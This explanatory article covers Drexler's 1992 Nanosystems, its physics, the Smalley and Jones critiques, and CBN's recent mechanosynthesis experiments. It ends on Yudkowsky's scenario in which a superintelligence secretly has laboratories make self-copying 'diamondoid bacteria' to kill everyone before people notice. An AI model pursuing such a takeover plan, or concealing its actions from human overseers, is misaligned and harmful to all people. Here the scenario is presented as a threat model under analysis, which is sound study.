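# Drexler's Nanosystems (1992) and nanotechnology in AI takeover scenarios

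## What Drexler proposed in Nanosystems

In *Nanosystems: Molecular Machinery, Manufacturing, and Computation* (1992), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler made the detailed case for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects in which every atom has a planned place. Machines about a hundred nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) would build these objects by joining small molecular fragments at chosen spots. The objects could include more such machines. Nobody has built the machines the book describes, and chemists and physicists have disputed whether anybody could. Some writers on artificial intelligence treat the book as a guide to what an AI far more capable than people might build, including as a means of taking control of the physical world.

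### Origins and reception

On 29 December 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman told the American Physical Society's annual meeting at Caltech that he saw nothing in physics against "maneuvering things atom by atom". He imagined a chemist writing down a molecule and a physicist putting the atoms where the chemist said. He suggested using ordinary machines to build smaller machines, which would then build even smaller ones. Feynman (1960) published the talk in a Caltech magazine two months later.

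As an MIT undergraduate in the 1970s, Drexler read about the molecular machines that biologists were finding in cells, and in 1981 he published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on what engineers might do with them. Cells already contain motors, pumps and program-controlled assembly lines made of protein. He argued that if people learned to design proteins, they could make their own molecular machines and use those to build a second generation from tougher materials. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) reprints that paper along with one from 1995 that condenses much of the argument of *Nanosystems*.

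Drexler became famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about the assembler, a molecular robot arm that could build almost anything stable, including copies of itself. He wrote about abundance and the repair of ageing bodies, and also about runaway replicators. According to Encyclopedia.pub, an online encyclopedia, MIT's departments of electrical engineering and computer science refused to approve his plan of study, so he took his doctorate through the Media Lab. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised his thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (Drexler, 1991), which he submitted to the School of Architecture and Planning. Drexler then revised the thesis and published it as the textbook *Nanosystems*.

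The book won a 1992 award for best computer science book, according to the post *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*. *Nanotechnology* (Eisenhart, 1992), an interview from the weeks around the book's publication, described enthusiasm and "equally vigorous nay-saying" among scientists, a good deal of snake oil at the edges of the field, and little American money for the research. Drexler had based his case on the designs' consistency with physical law, and according to Fourmilab, a sympathetic website, detractors scoffed but had trouble finding a law of physics that the designs broke.

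### The method

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler asked whether devices that nobody could yet build would work under known physics. The book contains no recipe that a laboratory could have followed in 1992. Drexler told Eisenhart that the bearings and gears he had designed with Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox PARC, "can't be built with anything like today's tools". In an appendix to the book he called this kind of inquiry "theoretical applied science", though he later preferred "exploratory engineering". The economist Robin Hanson quotes the later term in *My Critique Of Drexler*, along with Drexler's favourite precedent, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the principles of spaceflight decades before anyone had a rocket capable of it.

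Drexler aimed to establish a lower bound on what technology can do. Diamond provides a similar bound for tensile strength: nobody knows the greatest strength that matter can have, but it must be at least diamond's. Likewise, a design that holds up under calculation shows that technology can reach at least that far, even if a better design exists. This aim explains some of the book's odd choices. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, a chapter-by-chapter reading by a Stanford student preparing his own experiments, lists its ground rules: no nanoelectronic devices, no chemistry driven by light, room temperature, little interest in the optimal design, and a preference for wrongly rejecting a good design over wrongly accepting a bad one. Drexler chose mechanical parts largely because he could calculate how they behave.

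Drexler relied on approximations to calculate how his machines would behave, because an exact quantum treatment is out of reach for anything of useful size. Rintamaki points out that a grid of just ten points per coordinate for 300 atoms has 10⁹⁰⁰ points. Some of Drexler's models treat atoms as balls joined by springs, and others treat a nanometre-scale part as a smooth elastic solid. Rintamaki distrusts the smooth-solid models at this scale, and he thinks simulations are better at ruling out designs than at confirming them. Drexler argues in the 1995 paper that his machines can be modelled less accurately than ordinary chemistry requires. The yield of a reaction in a flask can depend on energy differences of about 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule, which are very hard to predict, whereas a stiff part held in a deep energy well stays in place even if the calculated depth is somewhat off. This is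 a good argument for the stiff parts, but it is weaker for the moments when bonds break and form, since the ball-and-spring models cannot describe those at all.

### Building by position

In a covalent bond, two atoms share electrons. A bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long. Breaking it takes roughly 140 times the typical energy of thermal motion at room temperature, so heat alone almost never breaks it at that temperature. In diamond, each carbon atom has four such bonds, which hold it in a rigid three-dimensional lattice.

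Drexler wanted to build with "diamondoid" materials, by which he meant any stiff solids with a dense three-dimensional network of covalent bonds, whether or not they are carbon throughout. Organic chemists use the word much more narrowly, for a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons, the simplest of which is adamantane, with ten carbon atoms. Those molecules are commercially available, while the diamondoid gears in *Nanosystems* are only designs.

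Chemists make complicated molecules by mixing simpler ones in solution and letting them collide. Each step must be selective enough that the right ends meet, and losses compound. Drexler calculates that at a yield of 90 per cent per step, which chemists consider high, 200 steps turn a tonne of starting material into less than a milligram of product, and a thousand steps leave nothing. He estimated that a cubic nanometre could hold any of more than 10¹⁴⁸ distinct diamondoid structures, but in 1995 chemists could make almost none of the irregular ones to order.

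Mechanosynthesis brings reactants together by guided motion instead of collisions. For example, a machine might extend a diamond surface that is inert because each of its outermost carbon atoms carries a hydrogen atom.

1. The arm lowers a tool whose tip binds hydrogen very strongly. The tip pulls off one chosen hydrogen and leaves behind a radical, a carbon atom with an unpaired electron, which will bond to nearly anything that touches it.
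2. The arm brings up another tool, this one loaded with a small reactive group such as a pair of carbon atoms, and positions it over the bare site.
3. It presses the load down until the gap is about a bond length. Electrons pair up and a bond forms.
4. The arm withdraws. For a moment the load has bonds to both tool and workpiece, and the step succeeds only if the bonds to the tool give way first, so the designer needs a tool that holds its load more loosely than the surface will.

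The spent tool then goes back for reloading. The tool's position alone determines which of a thousand identical sites reacts, whereas a chemist working in solution would need some chemical difference between the sites. The arm can also push, supplying mechanical energy to a reaction that would not otherwise occur. However, a radical will react with a stray water or oxygen molecule as readily as with its intended partner, so the work has to happen in a vacuum or an inert gas.

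Popular accounts describe this as building "atom by atom". Drexler told the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the phrase is technically inaccurate, because the machines would handle reactive molecules, not loose atoms. He also disowned the "universal assembler" that could make any possible object. Some stable structures may be impossible to build this way because they would not be stable when half-built.

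### Heat and the error rate

Everything the size of a molecule shakes at room temperature, so an arm aimed at one atomic site will sometimes be over the next one instead. Much of the argument in *Nanosystems* depends on how often this happens.

Treat the arm's tip as a mass on a spring of stiffness k_s, in newtons per metre. Statistical mechanics gives each such spring an average stored energy of ½kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. Setting ½k_sσ² equal to ½kT gives the spread σ of the tip's position:

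σ = √(kT / k_s)

At 300 kelvin, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a stiffness of 10 N/m gives a σ of 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Quantum uncertainty adds little for objects a nanometre across or larger, for which Drexler found the classical formula accurate to within a few per cent.

The tip's positions follow a bell curve, and its tail gives the error rate. The tip is exp(−k_sd²/2kT) times as likely to be over a wrong site at distance d as over the right one, where k_sd²/2 is the energy needed to bend the arm that far. For an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, that energy must be about 34.5 kT, since the natural logarithm of 10¹⁵ is 34.5. Neighbouring sites on one common diamond surface are 0.25 nanometres apart, so the stiffness must be at least 4.6 N/m. Drexler rounds this up to 5 N/m.

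Drexler compares the required stiffness of 5 N/m with that of a cubic nanometre of diamond, which is about 500 N/m in shear, and that of a single carbon–carbon bond, which is about 30 N/m in bending. An arm is a chain of parts and each joint makes it less stiff, but a total stiffness above 10 N/m looks attainable for a thick arm. For comparison, some cells copy DNA with about one wrong letter in 10¹¹, and they need error correction to do so.

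The error rate is sensitive to spacing, because the distance is squared inside an exponent. If the competing site is one bond length away, at 0.15 nanometres, even a 10 N/m arm errs only about once in 10¹² operations. The formula covers only cases where the right reaction happens in the wrong place. It does not cover other errors, such as a load staying stuck to its tool or the surface rearranging as the tool pulls away. If such an outcome competes with the intended one on energy alone, its energy must be about 34.5 kT higher for it to occur only once in 10¹⁵ operations. That gap is roughly a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond. Drexler considered misplacement the main identified source of defects, assuming thermally stable structures and moderate radiation. The chemist Richard Smalley later attacked him on the chemistry instead, which the spring formula does not address.

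### Bearings, gears and an arm

The middle of *Nanosystems* works through machine components at one ten-millionth scale, including sleeve bearings, spur and planetary gears, rollers, cams, clutches, ratchets, pumps and electric motors.

A sleeve bearing is a shaft turning inside a ring. At this size, individual atoms make both surfaces bumpy. Drexler keeps the bumps from catching by choosing a number of atomic rows around the shaft that shares no common factor with the number around the sleeve. Some bumps then climb while others descend, so the forces nearly cancel and the shaft turns with almost no resistance at any angle. The bearing needs no lubricant, and none would fit. Vibrations scattering across the interface still cause drag, but this grows with speed, so slower machines waste much less energy. Drexler and Merkle modelled bearings of this type with hundreds to thousands of atoms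 each.

Rintamaki thinks friction, not thermal wobble, is the real weak point. He objects that Drexler neglected how sliding surfaces deform one another, and notes that later studies of nanomechanical parts found forms of energy loss that the book missed. In the book's favour, experimenters have since found nearly frictionless sliding between mismatched crystal surfaces.

The showpiece design is a manipulator arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs by two of Drexler's allies, count 49 parts and about four million atoms, excluding the base, power supply and controls. The arm's stubby shape follows from the error calculation. A rod's resistance to bending rises with the fourth power of its width, so a slimmer arm would wobble far more. Fresh tools travel up a central channel and spent ones travel back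 down. In Drexler's account, the arm performs about a million operations a second with hardly any sensing of where the molecules are, relying on its stiffness for accuracy.

### The nanofactory

Rintamaki calculates that a single arm placing 10²⁴ atoms one at a time, at a million operations a second, would need 10¹⁸ seconds, or about thirty billion years. Drexler's solution is to use enormous numbers of arms, and a scaling law makes that more effective than it sounds.

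If a machine is made smaller and its parts move at the same speed, each cycle takes less time because the parts travel a shorter distance. A machine a tenth as long completes ten times as many cycles per second. The same mass of machinery therefore processes more material per second when it consists of smaller machines. In the 1995 paper, Drexler illustrated this by comparing an imaginary one-metre arm with an equal mass of arms a tenth of a micrometre long.

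| | One arm, 1 m | Arms of 0.1 µm, full speed | Arms of 0.1 µm, slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arms | 1 | 10²¹ | 10²¹ |
| Cycles per second | 1 | 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
| Throughput (kg per second) | 1 | 10⁷ | 10⁴ |
| Friction losses (watts) | 10 | 10⁸ | 10² |

The last column shows that running a thousand times slower cuts output by a factor of a thousand but friction by a factor of a million. Drexler added that these arrays were not complete systems, since they leave out transport, power, cooling and control. The factory he had already designed in *Nanosystems* runs at far lower rates.

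Freitas and Merkle describe the layout of that factory, a box of about one kilogram fed with a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting devices pick the wanted molecules out of the solution and line them up. Mills, in which belts and rollers repeatedly bring the same two reactive surfaces together, make standard parts in bulk, and these are combined into blocks up to a micrometre across. Manipulator arms then join the blocks into bigger ones, with each stage larger and slower than the one before. There are ten stages in all. The factory takes roughly an hour to make a product of about a kilogram, some 20 centimetres across, and gives off about 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat. If it can make all its own parts, it can make another factory in about the same time. The list of claims that opens Nanosystems gives a slightly more cautious figure of 10⁴ seconds, just under three hours, for a doubling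 of productive capital.

The arm and its supports contain perhaps ten million atoms. At a million operations a second, each adding one atom, the arm handles that many atoms in ten seconds, which is why the system could work so fast. An hour per kilogram leaves plenty of time for the rest of the system's work. But that rate also assumes that ten stages of machinery, most of which Drexler specified only in outline, work together without unforeseen losses. Rintamaki found the individual steps plausible but remained sceptical of the system as a whole.

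### The minimal assembler

In section 16.3 Drexler sketched a much smaller machine that could serve as a stepping stone to the first factory. Freitas and Merkle describe it as having about 100 moving parts and 2 × 10⁷ atoms in a shell about 100 nanometres across. It floats in a liquid full of feedstock molecules, each with a reactive end and a "handle" that receptors in the shell can grip to swing the molecule inside. The interior holds helium, which keeps out unwanted reactive molecules. An operator outside sends instructions by raising and lowering the pressure of the liquid. Pistons inside respond at different threshold pressures, which lets the operator control some twenty classes of actuator, though moving from one threshold to another also triggers every piston with a threshold in between.

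The device performs only about 200 operations a second, but that is enough to build something as complex as itself in about a day. Drexler set its tolerable error rate at 10⁻⁸ per operation, ten million times higher than the figure for mature systems. A copy takes 2 × 10⁷ operations, so it would contain 0.2 errors on average, and about four copies in five would have none. Freitas and Merkle note that Drexler gave no method for separating a finished copy from its parent without contaminating the clean space inside.

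Neither machine could operate on its own. The factory sits on a bench with a feed line. The minimal assembler can copy itself, but only in a bath of synthetic molecules that chemists have prepared, and only while someone outside applies the right sequence of pressures. A free-living replicator, the feared "grey goo", would have to find raw materials and energy in the open environment, refine them, carry its own instructions and keep its interior clean, all in a body the size of a bacterium. *Nanosystems* has no design for such a machine, which matters for AI takeover scenarios because the "diamondoid bacteria" in them are free-living.

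### Radical Abundance

Drexler came to regret how people had read *Engines*. In his 2006 letter to readers, he wrote that after further work he had rejected replicating assemblers, which he now thought a needlessly complicated and wasteful way to make things. He favored the desktop factory instead. People had also begun using "nanotechnology" for fine powders, coatings and small transistors, and for a while he called his own goal "molecular manufacturing".

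In *Radical Abundance* (2013), a book for general readers, Drexler changed the name again, to "atomically precise manufacturing". The historian McCray (2013), in *The Once & Future Nano King*, describes Drexler's book as a pivot away from the word "nanotechnology", which Drexler thought had become too vague and too politicised, largely because of his own writings. The new name did not persuade the chemists, and *Chemical & Engineering News* headed its review of the book "Delusions of Grandeur".

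Drexler still relied on the physics of *Nanosystems*, but his idea of the first steps had changed. In 1992 he told Eisenhart that the most attractive next step was to add an antibody fragment, as a gripper, to an atomic force microscope, which feels surfaces with a fine tip. He expected a first generation of instruments to take a few years and a few million dollars. By 2006 he emphasized molecules that assemble themselves. Designed DNA strands fold into frameworks of a million atoms, engineered proteins bind at chosen points on them, and those proteins can hold stiffer or electrically active components in place.

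When Drexler began arguing for protein design in 1981, many chemists thought it hopeless because they could not predict how natural proteins fold. He answered that engineers need only design proteins whose folding they can predict. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, that would leave more than anyone could use. He was right about protein design. William DeGrado's group at DuPont produced a protein designed from scratch in 1988, and by 2006 the work took weeks. The later stages pose a different problem, because proteins and DNA work in water, which the reactive tools that build diamondoid cannot touch. The last chapter of *Nanosystems* therefore plans for soft machines in solution to build somewhat stiffer ones, which then build the first sealed, inert workspace before any diamondoid part exists.

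## Can chemistry be done by positioning molecules? The critics and the experiments

In mechanosynthesis, a tool holds a reactive molecule over the right atom. The molecule must then form the intended bond and detach from the tool without disturbing its neighbours. The spring formula in *Nanosystems* deals with the positioning. The best-known criticism of the book concerned what happens next, and for three decades neither side had an experiment that could resolve much of the dispute.

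### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon. He was also a leading advocate of American funding for nanotechnology research. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

A chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so Smalley reasoned that a robot inserting one atom would have to control the others as well, with an extra arm for each. The reaction happens in a region about a nanometre across, and the arms, which are themselves made of atoms, would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would cling to the hand carrying it, so the robot often could not release it in the right spot. Finney (2001), a programmer who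 posted extracts from Smalley's article to a mailing list that August, thought it held nothing new for people who knew Smalley's criticisms.

Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December, with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a straw man. The proposed arms would carry reactive molecules whose atoms were already bonded to one another, so they would not need separate fingers to grip each atom. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, also work without such fingers.

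Smalley took the comparison with enzymes literally. He accepted that an assembler using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water. He argued that a water-based machine could not build anything unstable in water, and he listed silicon crystal, steel, copper, aluminium and titanium among the materials it could not make. He said a machine that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

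Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes. In what he called "machine-phase" chemistry, most side reactions never start because the wrong molecules never meet. The machine can also hold two reactants in the best alignment while they vibrate against each other more than 10¹² times a second, which has much the same effect as a catalyst. If a pairing still gave the wrong product, the designer would change the position, the reactants or the adjacent groups, or choose a different product.

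In the last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Molecules pressed together would react, he wrote, but mostly in the wrong way. He argued that the atoms have to follow one path through a space of many dimensions, and an arm controls only a few of those dimensions. Steering the atoms takes a large, carefully shaped group of surrounding atoms, much like an enzyme. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

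Drexler won the argument about fingers because none of his designs had them. Stickiness still constrains the tool, which must hold its load less firmly than the workpiece does. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water. The Foresight Institute, in *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*, pointed to almost two decades of research on enzymes working in other solvents. But those enzymes still do not make diamond, and Drexler, who co-founded the institute, had only calculations to support his own reactions. Only experiments could show how long the list of workable reactions was. Freitas and Merkle observed that both finger problems are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication, so if either were fatal, it would rule out the benchtop factory as well as swarms of nanobots.

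### Heat, surfaces and soft machines

The British physicist Richard Jones doubts Drexler's programme, but he wrote on his blog, Soft Machines, that Smalley had not decisively refuted it as sceptics wanted. When a friend of his asked a class at the University of Pennsylvania to judge the exchange, an overwhelming majority favoured Drexler. Jones collected what he thought were better objections in a post, *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He described it as the report he would write on a $50 million funding proposal, recommending rejection but an award of $2 million for preliminary studies.

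Jones first questioned whether the parts would keep their designed shapes. Atoms at a clean crystal surface usually shift from where a simple model puts them and form new bonds with one another, which surface scientists call reconstruction. Some very small diamond clusters end up with a surface layer of graphite-like carbon. The gears in *Nanosystems* are small clusters with odd shapes, strained bonds and a lot of surface. Their designers used software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. A strained part might still last if rearranging it took enough energy, but Jones wanted quantum calculations for specific parts before he would believe it.

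He accepted Drexler's method for calculating thermal wobble but objected that Drexler had applied it to only one engineering design, the tip of an arm, which has far fewer parts that must fit together than an engine does. An ordinary workshop can machine a one-inch part to within a ten-thousandth of an inch. For a part ten nanometres long, the same relative accuracy would be 0.001 nanometres, but the tip of an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m moves by about 0.02 nanometres. The mountings would wobble too, although simulations usually hold them fixed.

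Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took Drexler's proposals seriously, called the workshop comparison a red herring. He argued that parts at this scale can flex without wearing out, so a slightly tight fit does no harm. From the book's graphs, he estimated that the gap in a bearing could vary by 0.06 nanometres with little effect on how freely it turned. Jones answered that the force between two surfaces rises roughly exponentially as they close up, so a tight fit soon reaches the forces at which a 1992 simulation of sliding diamond surfaces had shown substantial friction, much more than *Nanosystems* allows for. The heat from friction makes a strained part more likely to rearrange. They did not resolve the point, and Jones asked for a room-temperature simulation of something like a gearbox. A reply to the LessWrong post *The hard limits of hard nanotech*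 notes that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This experimental evidence supports Drexler's calculation for the arm but reveals little about trains of gears.

Jones also doubted that a factory could keep its interior clean, because stray water or oxygen could come in with the raw material. Drexler was encouraged by the pumps in cell membranes, which let some molecules through and block others. Jones replied that these pumps work because they are flexible, and that they tolerate errors, whereas the factory's sorters would have to be rigid and almost perfect. *Nanosystems* contains only a rough sketch of such a sorter.

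These points stem from a disagreement about what engineers should conclude from living things. In his *Physics World* article *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones set out Drexler's reasoning that evolution built working molecular machines by blind trial out of soft, unpromising materials, so engineers with strong materials and deliberate designs ought to do much better. Jones thinks the softness is part of why biological machines work. In *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, he wrote that inside a cell, water molecules batter everything, viscosity overwhelms momentum, and surfaces attract one another strongly. Proteins use the battering to fold and assemble themselves, and some molecular motors turn it into directed motion. A rigid machine would have to resist these effects.

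Drexler's reply is to work without water, which removes the viscosity and the stray molecules but not the thermal vibration of the parts. But his preferred route starts in water, with proteins and DNA, and Jones could not see how to get from there to dry diamond machinery. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), he still found it completely unclear how to make the transition, but he also found it impossible to rule out on specific technical grounds.

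Both of Drexler's letters to Smalley had called for an independent scientific review. The US National Research Council came close to providing one in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. Its committee accepted that theorists could calculate the performance of molecular manufacturing systems, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions these systems would eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and efficiency. The committee left the question of feasibility open and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

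### Moriarty and the first step

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had practical experience that most participants lacked. His group had spent a decade moving single molecules with scanning probe microscopes. In December 2004 he wrote Phoenix an eight-page critique of Robert Freitas's plan for the first steps of diamond mechanosynthesis. Jones presented the critique in *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*.

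Freitas needed a way to attach a tool molecule to a handle large enough for a microscope to hold. He proposed growing diamond from hot gas around the molecule, so that the molecule would sit at the point of an upside-down pyramid. Moriarty agreed that a molecule can seed a diamond crystal, but nobody had grown one in that shape, and he saw no reason to expect that it would form. Phoenix pointed to Freitas's alternative of lowering a broken tip onto the molecule so that the two stuck together, but Freitas himself had called the result inferior, because nobody could properly control the number, position or stiffness of the tool molecules that stuck.

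Moriarty's broader complaint was that whenever he questioned a particular reaction, Drexler's supporters told him another would do. Jones summed this up as "if x doesn't work, then we'll just try y", and added that every discarded option moves the programme further from a machine that can build almost anything. Moriarty's example was a diagram in *Nanosystems* in which two tools converge at right angles on one hydrogen atom. He argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would collide there, so a version of the fat-fingers problem had returned for a specific reaction. Finney replied, in the comments on the full correspondence, that Moriarty was judging a mature technology by the tips of 2005, and that to refute the diagram he would have to show that nobody could ever make a slim enough tool.

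Finney was right about what Drexler had claimed, but his answer also meant that no experiment then possible could test the diagram. Moriarty wanted something he could test. He thought mechanosynthesis required a tool of chosen chemistry, so he did not count pulling atoms off a surface with an electric field or with a bare tip of unknown structure. By that standard, nobody had yet demonstrated even the simplest tool in the book, which removes a hydrogen atom with an ethynyl radical, a reactive pair of carbon atoms. Simulations of a tool for placing carbon on diamond had succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time, which he took as a bad sign for laboratory attempts. In *Debating Radical Nanotechnology* he named tips as the main obstacle and described the test he had set, a sequence of seven steps that uses tips with different chemical functions and regenerates a tip after it has delivered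 its load.

He had become more sceptical after studying *Nanosystems* closely, but he agreed to work with Freitas and won a British research fellowship to try diamond mechanosynthesis himself. Experiments began in October 2008. After about ten months, the Nottingham group switched from diamond to silicon, whose surface microscopists had studied far more thoroughly.

### Turning the microscope upside down

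CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa, eventually made a working version of the tool that Moriarty had found missing. The company has money from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. It employs dozens of researchers on mechanosynthesis, and its papers list Freitas and Merkle among their many authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes the instrument.

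An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls steeply with distance, so it traces the surface's shape. Nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, which is a problem for chemists. The CBN team reversed the arrangement by using a blunt silicon pyramid as the probe, heated to 1,200 °C until its top becomes a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across. Tall, identical molecules are scattered on a silicon wafer below. As the probe moves over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the terrace. The molecules are also the tools for working on the terrace.

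Each tool has a cage of adamantane, the simplest diamondoid in the organic chemist's sense, with one carbon atom replaced by germanium. Three legs fix the cage to the wafer. The germanium holds a pair of carbon atoms capped by a protective iodine atom. Chemists make the tools in flasks by ordinary synthesis, so nobody has to sharpen a tip to a single atom or grow a diamond handle. After a reaction, the operators move the probe to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result, then to carry out the next step. This avoids Moriarty's problem of regenerating the tip, but only because every tool is disposable.

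In the first demonstration, Barrera and colleagues stripped the iodine from a tool, aimed the exposed carbon radical at one hydrogen atom on the silicon, set the voltage to zero and moved the two together. They calculated that the hydrogen initially faces an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to move from the silicon to the carbon, and that this barrier shrinks to zero as the gap closes. The reaction can therefore happen even at 4.4 kelvin, where heat contributes almost nothing. They removed the single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. Drexler had proposed that mechanical force could replace heat in this way.

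### Placing carbon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added a carbon dimer to a silicon surface. They began with a silicon terrace capped by hydrogen and used voltage pulses to knock off two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough between rows of atoms. They removed the tool's iodine with a higher voltage, away from the site. They then centred the tool on the two bare silicon atoms, turned the voltage off and brought the tool closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres, retracting it and taking an image after each attempt. At some depth the outer carbon bonded to a silicon atom. When the tool drew back, the bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the free end of the dimer tipped over and bonded to the second silicon atom.

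They repeated this to write an X of nine dimers (eighteen carbon atoms). They also aimed tools at dimers already in place. This formed new carbon–carbon bonds and turned the dimers into four-carbon chains of a kind nobody had previously reported on silicon. A four-step sequence built two such chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a first dimer | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
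| Place a second beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one dimer to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

These yields multiply to give the whole sequence about a 70 per cent chance of working. The lowest yield is at the most crowded site, where the tool may bond to the finished chain by mistake or the growing chain may join its neighbour.

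The hydrogen caps mattered as much as the tool. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same company used the same germanium tool on bare silicon, it placed carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. So Smalley was right that pressing two molecules together is not enough and that the surrounding atoms must be controlled. But a layer of hydrogen kept most of them from reacting, without the need for fingers or an enzyme.

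Blue and colleagues then made a tool for removing silicon on purpose. They shortened the legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which strengthened the tool's hold on its own carbon pair. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, and the team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. In this experiment, "if x doesn't work, try y" succeeded. Smalley's list now has at least four entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing carbon on silicon and joining carbon to carbon.

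Theory was less reliable than Drexler's method requires. For the germanium tool, the calculated bond strengths were 5.200 electronvolts for germanium–carbon and 5.139 for silicon–carbon, which slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool. Yet on capped silicon the carbon nearly always transferred. The difference is about 2.4 kT at room temperature, far too small to guarantee either outcome. Jones's concern about surfaces was also justified, at least for bare silicon. When Blue and colleagues removed atoms from adjacent rows, the remaining atoms rearranged into new pairs, even in extreme cold.

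All these results come from one company, which has filed patents and treats its underlying data as intellectual property. The researchers identified the products by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, but an image cannot show directly whether a carbon pair has a double or a triple bond. For the four-carbon chain, the simulation predicted a dark line that the real images lacked, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. The identifications still look sound, because the image of the tool changes in a characteristic way once the tool has lost its carbon.

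### The distance to the book

The experiments used silicon, and the carbon lies on its surface in pairs and short chains. Nobody has yet built a piece of diamond lattice this way, let alone a gear. The carbon work was done at less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure and at 4 kelvin, where heat makes a given spring vibrate about a ninth as far as at room temperature. The bonding step needs no voltage, but the operators used voltage to prepare the site and uncap the tool. They also stopped to take an image after every approach, whereas Drexler's arm was meant to make a million placements a second with hardly any sensing.

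The experiments fall furthest short of Drexler's proposal in reliability. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of 100 faultless steps is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.07 per cent. For an even chance, each step would have to succeed 99.3 per cent of the time. Drexler's arm design has about four million atoms, and even his crude first assembler could tolerate only one error in 10⁸ operations. The 100 successes in 100 attempts at silicon removal do not show that anyone is near that error rate, since they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

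Checking every step and correcting errors could take small structures well past the limit that the raw yields imply, as long as each mistake is visible and reversible. Blue and colleagues found a stray silicon atom on one workpiece and removed it with another tool, and they called the removal a preliminary form of error correction. Moriarty had warned in 2005 that one successful cycle would not "open the flood gates", because *Nanosystems* gives no strategy for getting from reactions on a surface in a vacuum to the later stages of the programme. CBN has now completed hundreds of cycles, but chemists still have to make the tools in flasks.

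## Could an AI build such machines quickly? Yudkowsky's scenario and titotal's reply

At the pace of CBN's experiments, a nanofactory is a very long way off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years, thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field) could develop one very quickly.

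### The scenario and its versions

Yudkowsky (2008) described an early version of the scenario in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection. He imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one, so that a week would give it more than 19,000 years of thinking time. Such a mind would want what he called rapid infrastructure, a way to act on the physical world at large scale and at close to its own speed. His example was molecular nanotechnology, because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts for machines that copy themselves. He guessed that the AI might develop molecular nanotechnology about a week after it learned to predict how proteins fold, but added that the whole scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of". In a version from around 2013, the AI starts with proteins, uses them to make an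 artificial counterpart to the ribosome, and goes through two more stages before it reaches diamondoid.

Yudkowsky seems to have first used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in a Twitter post on 15 September 2021. It became well known through *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The scenario there depends on four premises:

1. Free-living, self-copying machines of strongly bonded material are physically possible.
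2. A superintelligence could design them largely by reasoning, with few experiments.
3. Existing laboratories could make the first stage to order, without knowing what it was for.
4. People would not notice in time to stop it.

Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model" of how an AI could kill everyone. He argues that if he can think of a route that physics allows, something much smarter could find one at least as good. He does not predict that an AI would choose this method. He uses nanotechnology as his example because he thinks Drexler and others have already shown what it could do at a minimum.

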